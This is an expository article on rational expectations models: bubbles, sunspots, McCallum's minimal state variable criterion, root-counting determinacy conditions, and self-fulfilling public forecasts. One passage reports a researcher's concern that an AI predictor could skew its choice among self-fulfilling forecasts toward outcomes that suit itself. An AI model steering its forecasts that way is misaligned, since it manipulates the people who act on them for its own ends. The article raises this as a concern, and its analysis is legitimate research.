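# Excluding bubble and sunspot forecasts: the minimal state variable rule, determinacy conditions and their use for influential predictors

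## Why a model or a forecast can have several self-fulfilling answers

A self-fulfilling expectation helps to cause the outcome it predicts. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals can make it fail. The same bank would have survived if they had expected it to and left their savings in place. Economic models in which outcomes depend on expectations often have several solutions in which everyone's expectations turn out to be correct. In some of these solutions, the outcome depends only on beliefs.

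Since about 1980, macroeconomists have used two main rules to discard the belief-driven solutions. Bennett McCallum's minimal state variable criterion keeps a solution that uses as few variables as possible, and Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn's root count shows whether a model has exactly one solution that stays within bounds. Any forecaster whose published forecasts people act on faces the same problem. Some AI safety researchers now ask how a machine predictor should choose among several answers that would each come true if it gave them.

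### Expectations that feed back on outcomes

The standard definition of a correct expectation comes from a model of a simple market. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, considered a good that nobody can store and that producers must start making one period before they sell it. Let p be the price and p^e the price that producers expect, both measured as deviations from their normal level. Demand falls by β units when the price rises by one unit, supply rises by γ units when the expected price rises by one unit, and the weather adds a random amount u to supply. The market clears when

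p = −(γ/β) p^e − u/β.

If β and γ are equal, producers who expect a price 10 above normal make so much that the price, weather aside, comes out 10 below normal. Only the expectation of a normal price avoids systematic error. Muth called expectations "rational" when they agree, on average, with the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he meant this as a description of firms, not as advice to them. A rational expectations solution is therefore a path for a model's variables on which people's expectations are the correct ones given that path. Producers need not foresee the weather, but their errors must follow no pattern they could have detected from the information they had.

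Muth's market has a single solution of this kind because a high expected price leads to a low actual price. By contrast, McCallum (1981) observed in *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* that many macroeconomic models have infinitely many solution paths, even when all their equations are linear. Some writers had considered this a serious weakness of the rational expectations hypothesis. McCallum replied that it is a general feature of dynamic models that include expectations, whether or not those expectations are rational.

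### An asset with many correct prices

Take an asset that pays its owner 5 at the end of every year, for ever, and suppose that buyers require a return of 5% a year. Today's price must then equal the payout plus next year's expected price, both discounted by one year:

price(t) = (E[price(t+1)] + 5) / 1.05,

where E[...] stands for the expectation that people hold in year t. A constant price of 100 satisfies this equation, since 105 divided by 1.05 is 100. It is also the discounted value of all the future payouts added together. The payout and the required return are the fundamentals of this model, that is, the variables that affect the outcome whether or not anyone expects them to. The price of 100 is the fundamental solution, the one that depends on fundamentals alone.

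Now suppose that the asset sells for 110 and everyone expects the extra 10 to grow by 5% a year. Next year's price will be 110.50. A buyer who pays 110 receives 5 in cash and gains 0.50 on the price, for a total of 5.50, which is exactly the required 5% return. The same is true for every later buyer. After 20 years the extra amount has reached about 26.5 and the price about 126.5, and everyone's expectations have been correct throughout. Any other positive starting amount would also work, so the equation has infinitely many solutions.

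The extra amount is a bubble component, which is added to the fundamental solution and exists only because people expect it. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, credits the basic idea to a 1983 paper by Edwin Burmeister, Robert Flood and Peter Garber. Diba and Grossman (1985), in *The Impossibility of Rational Bubbles*, describe a self-confirming belief that the price depends on something outside the fundamentals.

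A bubble can also burst at random. Suppose the extra 10 survives the year with probability 0.9 and vanishes otherwise. If it grows to about 11.67 when it survives, its expected value next year is still 10.50, so the buyer earns 5% on average, as before. *Rational Asset Price Bubbles* (Diba and Grossman, 1983) splits the general solution of such a model into a fundamental component, a deterministic bubble and a stochastic bubble.

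Most models include other conditions besides the price equation, and these may rule out some of these paths. A negative bubble is easy to exclude if owners can throw the asset away, because the price then cannot fall below zero. If the price started at 90, the shortfall of 10 would grow by 5% a year and push the price below zero within 48 years. Positive bubbles are harder to exclude. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, argued that they rely on the myopia of traders, which would rule them out among traders who plan consistently over the whole future. McCallum, however, points to theoretical work showing that asset price bubbles can occur even when everyone optimises, in models with overlapping generations, where old traders leave and new ones arrive. Whether the price of 110 is a real possibility therefore depends on who trades and for how long,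 which the price equation does not specify.

### Belief-driven solutions that stay bounded

The bubble in the asset price grows without limit, which suggests a simple remedy: discard every solution that explodes. The remedy fails for a different equation,

y(t) = 2 E[y(t+1)].

Here y might be the deviation of some economic quantity from its normal level, and today's deviation is twice the one that people expect for tomorrow. No outside variable enters, so the fundamental solution is y = 0 in every period. But the equation only requires the expected value of y(t+1) to be half of y(t). Any path of the form

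y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + e(t+1)

therefore solves it, provided that e(t+1) is noise that nobody can predict, with an average of zero. Let the noise be +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. If y is 1 today, it will be 1.5 or −0.5 tomorrow. The average of the two is 0.5, and twice 0.5 is 1, as the equation requires. A path that starts at zero never leaves the range from −2 to 2, however long it runs. A coin with smaller or larger stakes gives another solution, as does any other unpredictable random variable of limited size, so there are infinitely many bounded solutions and the ban on explosions removes none of them.

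The coin in this example is a sunspot, a random variable unrelated to fundamentals that moves outcomes because people expect it to. David Cass and Karl Shell gave the term this meaning. In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), they used it for purely "extrinsic" uncertainty, which doesn't change anyone's tastes, endowments or production possibilities. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had thought that actual sunspots might affect harvests, which would make them fundamentals.

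Cass and Shell's model shows that sunspots can matter even when people agree on the odds and markets are complete. It has two goods and two generations. The older generation can trade securities that pay out according to whether sunspots appear, but the younger generation arrives after the outcome is known, too late to insure against it. If everybody could trade in advance and shared the same beliefs about the odds, sunspots would not affect who consumes what. With the younger generation absent from the securities market, an equilibrium without sunspot effects still always exists, but equilibria with such effects can exist alongside it.

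The difference between the asset and the second equation comes down to one number. Both have the form

y(t) = a E[y(t+1)] + fundamentals,

where a measures how strongly the value expected for tomorrow acts on today's value. Take any solution and subtract the fundamental one from it. The fundamentals cancel, and the remainder b has to satisfy b(t) = a E[b(t+1)], which is the same as E[b(t+1)] = b(t)/a. For the asset, a is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Buyers discount the future, so an excess of 10 today needs an expected excess of 10.50 tomorrow to justify it, and a still larger one the year after. In the second equation a is 2. Expectations act with double force, so a deviation of 1 today needs only an expected deviation of 0.5 tomorrow, and the effect of each coin toss dies away while new tosses keep the path moving. Root counting extends this comparison to models with many variables.

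McCallum insists that a bubble component need not explode. In many models, infinitely many solutions are all stable, so an economist cannot single out one of them by requiring stability.

### A single public forecast

Several self-fulfilling answers can exist even without a long sequence of periods. A forecaster might publish a single number p, the probability of an event or the value of some quantity, to people who may act on it. The reaction function f maps the published forecast to the probability or value that results. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is correct once published.

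Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if no newspaper printed a forecast, and each point by which a printed forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points from voters who like to back a winner. If the newspapers print 52%, the candidate gets 52.4% and the forecast is wrong. If they print 52.5%, the candidate gets 52.5%, so the forecast is correct. These numbers are invented, but Pons and Tricaud found that published rankings of candidates do change how people vote. The UCLA Anderson Review describes their study, which covered 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections.

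Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are in general impossible, because the public can react in ways that defeat them. Two papers from 1954 answered him. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else sees, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite the reactions to it. They studied a commodity market. The other paper, by Herbert Simon, dealt with election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) recounts in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both papers used Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that a correct public prediction exists whenever the reaction function is continuous and bounded.

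For a single probability, the proof needs only a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, attribute to Simon. The drawing is a unit square with the forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability f(p) on the vertical axis. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the bottom corner, and ends on the right edge, at or below the top corner. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch or cross the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

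Without the continuity condition, a self-fulfilling forecast may not exist. If any flood forecast of 50% or more leads a town to build defences that are certain to work, and any lower forecast leads to no defences and a certain flood, then every forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

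Proving that a self-fulfilling forecast exists also does not show the forecaster how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and might never find the correct number. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, largely removed this obstacle by proving that an algorithm can efficiently learn calibrated forecasts from observed reactions. The algorithm does not need to know the reaction function, which may even have jumps, but its forecasts must be allowed to be random.

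None of these results guarantees that only one forecast is correct. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) lists this as a disadvantage of Brouwer's theorem, which doesn't guarantee stability either. Grunberg, looking back in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), likewise wrote only that "at least one" correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with several self-fulfilling answers. The founder of a company asks a predictor how likely the company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the predictor announces 0.1, investors stay away and the chance of success is 0.1. If it announces 0.9, money and effort arrive and the chance is 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also be correct, but unstable. On the simplest drawing of f, the curve crosses the diagonal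 from below to above at that point, so a forecast slightly under 0.8 produces an even lower chance of success, and one slightly over 0.8 produces an even higher one.

### Which solution to keep, and who chooses it

Accuracy cannot settle the founder's case, because all three forecasts would be correct. Choosing by accuracy can even lead to a useless forecast. Suppose an event always occurs with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecast of 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated but gives the reader no information about whether the event will occur, even though the forecaster could have announced 0 or 1 and left no uncertainty. Perdomo proved more generally that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still explain none of the variation in them.

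The choice therefore needs some other basis, and the possible bases differ in who makes the choice. An economist solving a model on paper can keep whichever solution is useful to study. McCallum defends his criterion partly on this ground, as a way of classifying solutions that identifies the one without bubbles or sunspots. The claim that actual markets follow that solution is a separate hypothesis, which he thinks economists should test. In a market, nobody selects the solution. John Taylor proposed in 1977 that economists keep the solution with the smallest variance, but McCallum objected that no individual has any incentive to bring that solution about, so there is no particular reason to expect it in practice. A central bank, however, can commit to a policy that leaves only one bounded solution.

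A forecaster with a large audience chooses among self-consistent answers. Heitzig worries that a capable AI system could skew its rule for choosing towards outcomes that suit it, such as a world that is easier to predict. Economists' practice suggests restricting the predictor to the answer that rests on fundamentals. In the asset model that answer is easy to identify, since 100 is both the value of the payouts and a price that satisfies the equation. In the election, the forecast that ignores its own influence is 52, but publishing it produces a result of 52.4, so it is not self-fulfilling.

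## Finding the minimal state variable solution

Unlike the asset model, many macroeconomic models contain lagged variables. For example, this year's inflation may depend on last year's because the central bank reacts to it. In such a model, several solutions can use exactly the same variables, so excluding irrelevant variables doesn't distinguish between them. The minimal state variable (MSV) criterion, which McCallum proposed in 1981 and published in a journal in 1983, selects one linear solution even in these cases.

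### The steps of the procedure

A state variable is anything already fixed, or coming from outside the model, that helps to determine this period's outcomes. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidates: a constant, the current shocks and any lagged values.
2. Delete every variable that the solution can do without. The set is minimal when nothing more can go without losing a solution that is valid for all the parameter values the model admits.
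3. Guess that each outcome is a linear function of the remaining variables, with unknown coefficients.
4. Work out the expectations that the guess implies, put them into the model and match the coefficients on each variable.
5. If more than one set of coefficients fits, keep the set that stays minimal in every special case. When a lagged variable drops out of the model, its coefficient in the solution must go to zero.

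Sometimes the deletion in step 2 is enough to leave a single solution. John Taylor's 1977 model reduces to one equation that links the current price level, a current shock and the prices people expected one period earlier. For some parameter values Taylor found infinitely many bounded solutions, in which last period's price and last period's shock also matter. McCallum deletes both variables because neither appears in the equation. In the solution that remains, the price equals a constant plus a multiple of the current shock. Taylor's criterion of smallest variance leads to the same solution here.

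### A money-demand model with two candidate solutions

Step 5 matters when the lagged variable belongs in the model. McCallum illustrates it with Phillip Cagan's money-demand equation,

m(t) − p(t) = γ + α E[Δp(t+1)] + ξ(t),

where m and p are the logarithms of the money stock and the price level, Δ marks the change since the previous period, and Δp is therefore inflation. The number α is negative. If it is −4, one more percentage point of expected inflation makes people hold about 4% less money in real terms. The term ξ is a shock to money demand whose effect is permanent, and u(t) is its unpredictable change in period t. The central bank sets money growth according to past inflation:

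Δm(t) = μ₀ + μ Δp(t−1).

Taking the change in the first equation and substituting the central bank's rule gives

μ₀ + μ Δp(t−1) = Δp(t) + α E_t[Δp(t+1)] − α E_{t−1}[Δp(t)] + u(t),

where the subscript on E shows when people form the expectation. The state variables are a constant, last period's inflation and the current shock, so the guess is

Δp(t) = k + π Δp(t−1) + s u(t).

Here π is just an unknown coefficient. If the guess is right, people expect inflation of k + π Δp(t) next period, and last period they expected k + π Δp(t−1) for this one. After substitution, the terms in Δp(t−1) match only if

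μ = (1 − α)π + απ².

With α = −4 this becomes μ = 5π − 4π², a quadratic equation with two roots:

π = (5 ± √(25 − 16μ)) / 8.

When μ = 0, the central bank ignores past inflation, and the roots are 0 and 1.25. The root of 1.25 describes inflation that rises because people expect it to. If prices rise by 1% while the money stock stays constant, real money holdings fall by 1%, which people accept only if they expect inflation to rise to 1.25% next period. If it does, inflation must be higher still in the period after that. The economist Fischer Black concluded from such paths in 1974 that a constant money stock leaves inflation undetermined. McCallum replied that Black had overlooked the solution with zero inflation.

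When μ = 0, last period's inflation does not appear in the model, so step 5 requires π = 0. The formula gives this value with the minus sign, so McCallum uses that sign for every other value of μ.

| μ | Root kept | Root discarded | Which solutions stay bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.08 | 2.33 | Neither |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | The MSV solution only |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.14 | The MSV solution only |
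| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.88 | Both |

At μ = 0 and μ = 0.5, discarding explosive paths gives the same answer as the MSV rule. At μ = 1.3, the central bank raises money growth by more than past inflation. Both solutions then settle down after a disturbance, so stability doesn't determine which to choose, but the MSV rule still selects the root 0.37. Once μ exceeds about 1.56, the roots are no longer real. In McCallum's view, the model then has no sensible solution, because people expect money to grow too fast to be willing to hold it.

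At μ = −10 the central bank cuts money growth by ten points for each point of past inflation, and the MSV solution itself explodes. Inflation of 1% leads to deflation of 1.08%, then inflation of 1.16%, and the swings keep widening. This happens whenever μ is below −9. McCallum counts his rule's ability to select an explosive solution as a merit. One purpose of such a model is to find out which policies destabilise the economy, and an economist who keeps only stable solutions assumes in advance that none do.

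### A classification and a hypothesis about markets

The procedure leaves a single solution because McCallum designed it to. This is enough to classify solutions, but not to establish his separate hypothesis that actual markets are generally free of bubbles, because a definition does not determine what people in a market will expect. In the model with a constant money stock, inflation that grows by a quarter each period and zero inflation both satisfy every equation, and labeling the first a bubble does not rule it out.

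McCallum concedes that equilibrium theory gives no general reason to rule out bubbles, but he finds it plausible that markets are free of them. He argues that the solutions can be counted in two ways. Economists often label them by the initial rate of inflation, and only one of infinitely many initial rates starts a path without a bubble, so that path looks like a rare exception. They could also label the solutions by the root π, which has only two possible values, one of them bubble-free. McCallum sees no way to tell which count is relevant. His argument answers the objection that bubble-free paths are exceptional, but it is not evidence that markets follow them, because neither count measures how likely people are to hold one expectation or the other.

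The name "bubble-free" also needs a defence, since both roots belong to solutions in the same state variables. Desgranges and Gauthier (2003), in *Uniqueness of Bubble-Free Solution in Linear Rational Expectations Models*, observed that step 5 seems at first sight to have nothing to do with the definition of a bubble. They devised a separate test, which asks whether sunspots can disturb a solution. It applies to equations such as

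y(t) = 0.8 E[y(t+1)] + 0.3 y(t−1),

with numbers chosen here for convenience. Two solutions use only last period's value. In one of them y shrinks to 0.5 of its size each period, and in the other to 0.75. The MSV solution is the path with factor 0.5, because the same root goes to zero if the 0.3 does.

Now suppose that people watch an irrelevant signal with two states and believe that y will shrink slightly less in one state than in the other. If they expect a factor of g next period, the factor this period is 0.3/(1 − 0.8g). Near 0.5, raising g by 0.03 raises the current factor by only about 0.02. The deviation would have to keep growing, like the bubble in the asset price, so such a belief cannot sustain itself. Near 0.75, the same increase in g raises the current factor by about 0.045. A deviation today then requires an expected deviation only two-thirds as large tomorrow, which a persistent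 signal can provide.

Desgranges and Gauthier proved that the contrast holds for all models with one variable, any number of lags, forecasts one period ahead and real roots of different sizes. In these models, sunspot fluctuations never arise close to the MSV solution, but they can arise arbitrarily close to every other solution with the same number of lags. This gives the label a meaning that doesn't depend on step 5. The proof concerns which beliefs could come true, so the hypothesis about actual markets still has to be tested against data.

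### Challenges to uniqueness

The claim that the solution is unique met an early counterexample. Froot and Obstfeld (1989), in *Intrinsic Bubbles*, who wanted to explain American stock prices, studied a share whose dividend D is the only state variable. The logarithm of D follows a random walk with trend g and yearly variance σ², and investors require a return of r. The fundamental price is a fixed multiple κ of the dividend. But the price

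P = κD + bD^λ

also satisfies the pricing equation for any value of b, provided that λ is the positive root of

λ²σ²/2 + λg − r = 0.

With no trend, a required return of 5% and a variance of 0.025, κ is about 25.8 and λ is exactly 2. The square of the dividend then grows on average at the required rate of return, as a bubble component must. The price therefore has a bubble component for every positive b, even though it doesn't depend on a coin toss or the calendar date.

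Froot and Obstfeld concluded that McCallum's approach gives a unique answer only with a further condition, such as a linear price function. McCallum answered that linearity is part of the definition. He had not stated this in 1983 because he wrongly assumed that linear models have only linear solutions. The reply restores uniqueness but weakens the original rationale. McCallum had objected to bubbles because they let irrelevant variables affect the outcome, but a dividend is relevant to the price of a share. Requiring linearity excludes solutions in which the price depends on the squared dividend, but it doesn't show that investors would never price a share that way.

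How the economist writes the model matters too. Step 5 needs a special case in which the lagged variable disappears. If theory requires its coefficient to be at least 0.2, that case lies outside the model and the rule has nothing to work with. The same algebra can also describe different causes. The equation for y above can be rearranged as

E[y(t+1)] = 1.25 y(t) − 0.375 y(t−1).

In this form, the equation might describe a process with inertia, in which today's and yesterday's values produce tomorrow's. Its natural solution is then a path with two lags. If expectations of tomorrow's value actually drive today's, however, that path contains a bubble component. McCallum, in *Causality Structure and the Uniqueness of Rational Expectations Equilibria*, argues that a usable model must specify which kind of influence is at work, and links different causal specifications to different solutions.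 Economists therefore need to know the causal structure before applying the rule, and they cannot learn it from the fitted numbers alone.

David Backus raised a broader objection. Backus (1985), in *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, argued that McCallum's technique closely resembles the usual stability conditions and fails to give a unique bounded solution when they fail. The money-demand model seems to refute this, because at μ = 1.3 the MSV rule keeps one of two stable roots. But the coefficient on the shock tells against the example. Matching the terms in u(t) gives

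s = −1/(1 + απ),

which has no finite value when α = −4 and π = 0.25. The MSV root reaches 0.25 at μ = 1. A small rise in μ from 0.99 to 1.01 moves s from about −75 to about +75. At μ = 0.5 a rise in the demand for money lowers inflation, as one would expect, but at μ = 1.3 it raises inflation.

In 1981, McCallum found a similar jump in another version of the model and proposed that admissible parameter values lie on only one side of it. McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, likewise reserves the term "well formulated" for models without implausible discontinuities. Step 5 requires μ = 0 to be admissible, so this restriction would confine μ to values below 1. It would remove the whole range in which stability cannot be used to choose between solutions, and in this model Backus would be right.

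His conclusion doesn't hold for every model. If an unpredictable shock enters the equation for y with a coefficient of 1, its effect in the MSV solution is a moderate 1.67, with no jump between this case and the special case without a lag. The MSV rule then leaves a single bounded solution, where requiring stability alone leaves many. McCallum's procedure still depends heavily on parameter restrictions. Scarth (1985) pointed out in *A note on non-uniqueness in rational expectations models* that it often needs them, and argued that in some cases the model's dynamics justify them less ambiguously than do the special parameter values McCallum examines.

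The criterion still largely doesn't cover nonlinear models. McCallum wrote in 1999 that one can identify an MSV solution in some of them, but that nobody had yet developed a general analysis. The reaction function in the company founder example is nonlinear, since a straight line cannot cross the diagonal at exactly three points. Steps 3 to 5 therefore give no way to choose among the three self-consistent forecasts.

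### Continuity as expectations lose their effect

McCallum later proposed a different justification for the same choice. McCallum (2010), in *A Continuity Refinement for Rational Expectations Solutions*, starts from the equation

y(t) = a E[y(t+1)] + c y(t−1),

where a again measures the effect of expectations. If a is zero, expectations play no part and the solution is plainly y(t) = c y(t−1). A very small a should therefore change the solution very little. The refinement requires the solution's coefficients to vary continuously with the model's parameters, including the point where a is zero.

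When c = 0.3 and a moves from 0.01 to −0.01, one root moves from 0.301 to 0.299, and the other jumps from about 99.7 to about −100.3. Only the root near 0.3 passes the test. The refinement excludes sunspots for the same reason. In McCallum's general sunspot solution, the coefficient on last period's value is 1/a, which grows without limit as a approaches zero. The coin-toss solutions of y(t) = 2 E[y(t+1)] belong to this family, with a coefficient of 0.5, so the refinement excludes them too, even though they all stay bounded.

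A reader asked McCallum why behaviour near a = 0 should matter in a model where a is 0.95. He answered that an economist should first choose a solution formula that behaves sensibly for all the parameter values the model permits, and only then insert the values for a particular economy. This is a reasonable way to choose a formula, but a weaker basis for predicting what an economy will do. Belief-driven outcomes are most plausible where expectations have strong effects, and a formula's sensible behaviour when expectations have no effect is little evidence about such an economy.

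The refinement also leads to the MSV solution in models with many variables, but finding it takes more work. A model with m variables can have up to (2m)!/(m!)² candidate solutions of the fundamental form, which is 20 for three variables and 184,756 for ten. Each candidate corresponds to a different division of the system's eigenvalues into two equal groups. McCallum multiplies all the coefficients on lagged variables by a number that falls gradually from 1 to 0, and follows the path of each eigenvalue. The right group is the one whose eigenvalues all go to zero. Harald Uhlig objected that two of the paths may cross, after which it is unclear which one to follow. McCallum responds by assuming that each path continues without a kink. He had suggested in 1999 that, in practice, an economist can usually start with the smallest eigenvalues and trace the paths only when there is reason to suspect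 a different answer.

### Solving forward from a distant horizon

In *Refining linear rational expectations models and equilibria*, Cho and McCallum (2015) propose a test for the model and a condition for the solution. The test, called forward convergence, is to work out what happens as people look further and further ahead. It builds on a method that Seonghoon Cho published with Antonio Moreno in 2011.

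In the equation with a = 0.8 and c = 0.3, people who ignored the future would produce y(t) = 0.3 y(t−1). If they expect a factor of 0.3 next period, the current factor becomes 0.3/(1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.39. Repeating the calculation gives 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, eventually settling at 0.5, the MSV root. A model passes the test if all its coefficients settle in this way, including those on the shocks.

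At each stage the calculation also leaves a remainder, which is the expected value of y at the horizon multiplied by a weight. The no-bubble condition requires this remainder to approach zero as the horizon moves further into the future. In the example, the weight eventually grows by a third with each added period. On the path with factor 0.5, y halves each period, so the remainder shrinks by a third each time, toward zero. On the path with factor 0.75, the fall in y exactly offsets the growing weight, so the remainder does not vanish. However far ahead people look, part of today's value still depends on what they expect beyond the horizon. This path therefore contains a bubble component even though y itself dies away.

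Forward convergence also replaces some of the case-by-case restrictions on parameters. Suppose a shock in the same equation keeps 0.9 of its size from one period to the next. Eventually, each added period of foresight multiplies the shock's calculated effect by 1.2, so the effect grows without limit. The MSV formula still gives a coefficient of −8.3, which implies that a shock that directly raises y would end up lowering it. Under forward convergence, the model is rejected and the coefficient is not used. The money-demand model fails in the same way at μ = 1.3 because its shocks are permanent.

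Mussa (1984) examined models with infinitely many convergent solutions in *Rational Expectations Models with a Continuum of Convergent Solutions* and found that none of these solutions responded sensibly to the expected future paths of outside variables. Three of the models had natural finite-horizon versions, which either had no solution or had solutions that did not approach any solution of the infinite-horizon model as the final date moved further away. Driskill (2002) suggested in *A Proposal for a Selection Criterion* that people coordinate their beliefs on the limit of the finite-horizon equilibrium. Mussa's examples show that this limit need not exist, in which case the economist has to reconsider the model before choosing a solution. Even a unique bounded solution does not guarantee that the model is sound, since Cho and McCallum find that such a solution makes economic sense in most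 cases but not all.

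## Counting roots to see whether one bounded solution exists

Standard software for solving macroeconomic models counts roots rather than looking for the MSV solution. Blanchard and Kahn (1980) set out this method for models of any size in *The Solution of Linear Difference Models under Rational Expectations*. It compares the number of variables that can jump when expectations change with the number of explosive roots, which are the independent ways in which the system can grow without bound. If the two numbers match, there is normally exactly one bounded solution.

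### Deriving the condition

The first step is to write the model in first-order form, so that next period's values depend only on this period's. A longer lag fits this form if the economist treats the lagged value as an extra variable. Each variable is then either predetermined, meaning fixed by the past, or a jump variable, which can move immediately when expectations change.

Let k be a firm's stock of machinery and q its share price, both measured as deviations from their normal levels. Past investment has fixed k, but q can take any value today. With invented numbers, the system is

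k(t+1) = 0.9 k(t) + 0.2 q(t)

E[q(t+1)] = 0.1 k(t) + 1.2 q(t).

Each equation contains both variables, which makes the long-run behavior hard to see. Two combinations of k and q, however, evolve independently of each other:

u = k + 3.56q, with E[u(t+1)] = 1.26 u(t)

s = k − 0.56q, with E[s(t+1)] = 0.84 s(t).

The growth factors 1.26 and 0.84 are the eigenvalues, or roots, of the matrix [0.9, 0.2; 0.1, 1.2], and its left eigenvectors supply the weights 3.56 and −0.56. The combination s dies away from any starting value. The combination u is expected to grow by 26% a period unless it is exactly zero. A bounded solution therefore needs u = 0 in every period, which means

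q = −0.28k.

Economists call this line the saddle path. If k is 1, the share price q must start at −0.28, and both variables then shrink by 16% a period. If q starts at −0.27 instead, people's expectations are still correct, but q reaches about 0.9 after 20 periods and 85 after 40.

The same steps work for larger systems. The economist sets every combination with an unstable root to zero. This gives M₁k + M₂q = 0, so q = −M₂⁻¹M₁k, where k and q are now lists of variables and M₁ and M₂ are matrices of weights. If outside variables have a predictable future, each unstable combination equals a discounted sum of their expected values instead of zero, much as the asset price of 100 equals the discounted sum of the payouts.

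*Linear rational expectations models*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies the method to a small model of output, inflation and the interest rate. If the equations are simulated forward without restriction, the variables explode, even though expectations are always fulfilled. The model has three predetermined variables and two jump variables. Three roots are stable, at 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9, and two are unstable, the complex pair 1.07 ± 0.09i, which produces widening cycles. Setting the two unstable combinations of variables to zero determines output and inflation, and the effects of every shock then fade.

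### One bounded solution, infinitely many or none

Each unstable root imposes one condition, and each jump variable provides one value that can adjust to meet a condition. Changing one coefficient in the machinery example can produce either of the other two outcomes.

| Matrix | Roots | Unstable roots | Bounded paths from a nonzero k |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 0.2; 0.1, 1.2] | 0.84 and 1.26 | 1 | One, with q = −0.28k |
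| [0.9, 0.2; 0.1, 0.7] | 0.63 and 0.97 | 0 | Infinitely many |
| [1.2, 0.2; 0.1, 1.2] | 1.06 and 1.34 | 2 | None |

With two stable roots, the share price can start anywhere and the system still returns to normal. The price can also react to a coin toss in every later period, as long as the reaction averages zero. With two unstable roots, both combinations would have to be zero, and a single jump variable can't make them both zero unless k is also zero.

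Counting roots also explains how many bounded solutions the two one-variable models from the beginning have. The asset price is a jump variable with a root of 1.05, so it has one bounded solution. The equation y(t) = 2 E[y(t+1)] has a jump variable with a root of 0.5, so it has infinitely many.

Under indeterminacy, some solutions are simpler than others. Chatelain and Ralf (2014) prove in *A finite set of equilibria for the indeterminacy of linear rational expectations* that, when the stable roots are all different, only finitely many solutions tie the jump variables to the predetermined ones by a fixed linear rule. In the second row of the table there are two, q = 0.37k and q = −1.37k. The MSV criterion would keep q = 0.37k, because its coefficient goes to zero as the 0.1 that links the expected share price to machinery goes to zero. That solution corresponds to the larger root, 0.97, so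 the usual shortcut of starting with the smallest roots would select the wrong solution here.

### The rank condition

Having as many unstable roots as jump variables does not quite guarantee exactly one bounded solution. The matrix [1.2, 0; 0.1, 0.7] has one unstable root, 1.2, and one jump variable, the share price q. The zero means that q has no effect on investment. Machinery, k, grows by 20% a period whatever q does, so no choice of q can prevent the explosion. If k happened to be zero, nothing would determine q.

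The rank condition detects this failure by requiring M₂, the matrix of the jump variables' weights in the unstable combinations, to be invertible. In this example M₂ is the single number zero, which has no inverse. Software often tests an equivalent condition on another matrix and prints a warning if the test fails.

A model can also pass the test by a narrow margin. If the zero becomes 0.01, there is exactly one bounded solution, q = −50k. The share price has so little influence on investment that it has to move enormously to keep the stock of machinery bounded. The model satisfies both the root count and the rank condition, but such a large reaction is a reason to re-examine it before relying on it.

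### Klein's and Sims's matrix methods

To put the model in first-order form, the economist has to invert the matrix that multiplies next period's values. This matrix is often singular, so it has no inverse. A common reason is that the model includes an equation linking only current values, such as an accounting identity.

Even Muth's market causes this problem, as King notes in his lecture slides on *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models*. Muth solved his model easily by hand, but Blanchard and Kahn's original method cannot solve it. King and Watson (1998), in *The solution of singular linear difference systems under rational expectations*, showed that a singular system has a unique stable solution if it meets a rank condition and the determinant of Az − B is nonzero for at least one number z. Here A multiplies next period's expected values and B multiplies this period's values. In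 a model like Muth's, the determinant would be zero for every z only if the price rose one for one with the expected price. The equation would then restrict the weather and leave the price undetermined.

Paul Klein's method, published in 2000, avoids the division. It rotates both matrices until they are triangular, with zeros below the diagonal, and takes the ratios of their diagonal entries as the roots. Dividing by a zero entry gives an infinite root, which counts as unstable. The online chapter uses this method for a central bank that follows a targeting rule, under which the interest rate appears in only one equation. The chapter first treats the interest rate as predetermined and then as a jump variable. The second version adds one jump variable and one infinite root, so the two counts still match, and the solution is the same.

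Sims (1995), in a paper also called *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models*, removes the need to sort the variables at all. His method replaces each expectation with the actual value and a forecast error, and then solves for the errors. Suppose that a shock z hits the stock of machinery in the first example and that η is the surprise in the share price. The unstable combination then follows

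u(t) = 1.26 u(t−1) + z(t) + 3.56 η(t).

To keep u at zero, the surprise must be η = −0.28z. More generally, a bounded solution exists if forecast errors can offset every shock to the unstable combinations. It is unique if these offsets also determine how the errors affect the rest of the system. Sims states both as matrix conditions that a computer can check.

With the matrix [1.2, 0; 0.1, 0.7], both conditions fail even though the counts match, with one unstable root and one jump variable. The unstable combination is k itself, and η does not enter it, so nothing can offset the shock or determine η.

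### Reasons to discard explosive paths

None of these methods gives a reason to discard the explosive paths. Some models do, through a transversality condition, which is part of optimal planning over an unlimited future. It requires the present value of the wealth that people expect to hold at a future date to approach zero as that date gets further away, since otherwise they could consume more without ever running out.

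The asset that sells for 110 violates this condition if its owners live forever. The extra 10 grows by 5% a year and people discount it at 5%, so its present value is always 10. An owner who never sells gives up 110 for payouts worth 100, so they would do better to sell now. If everyone reasons this way, the price cannot stay at 110.

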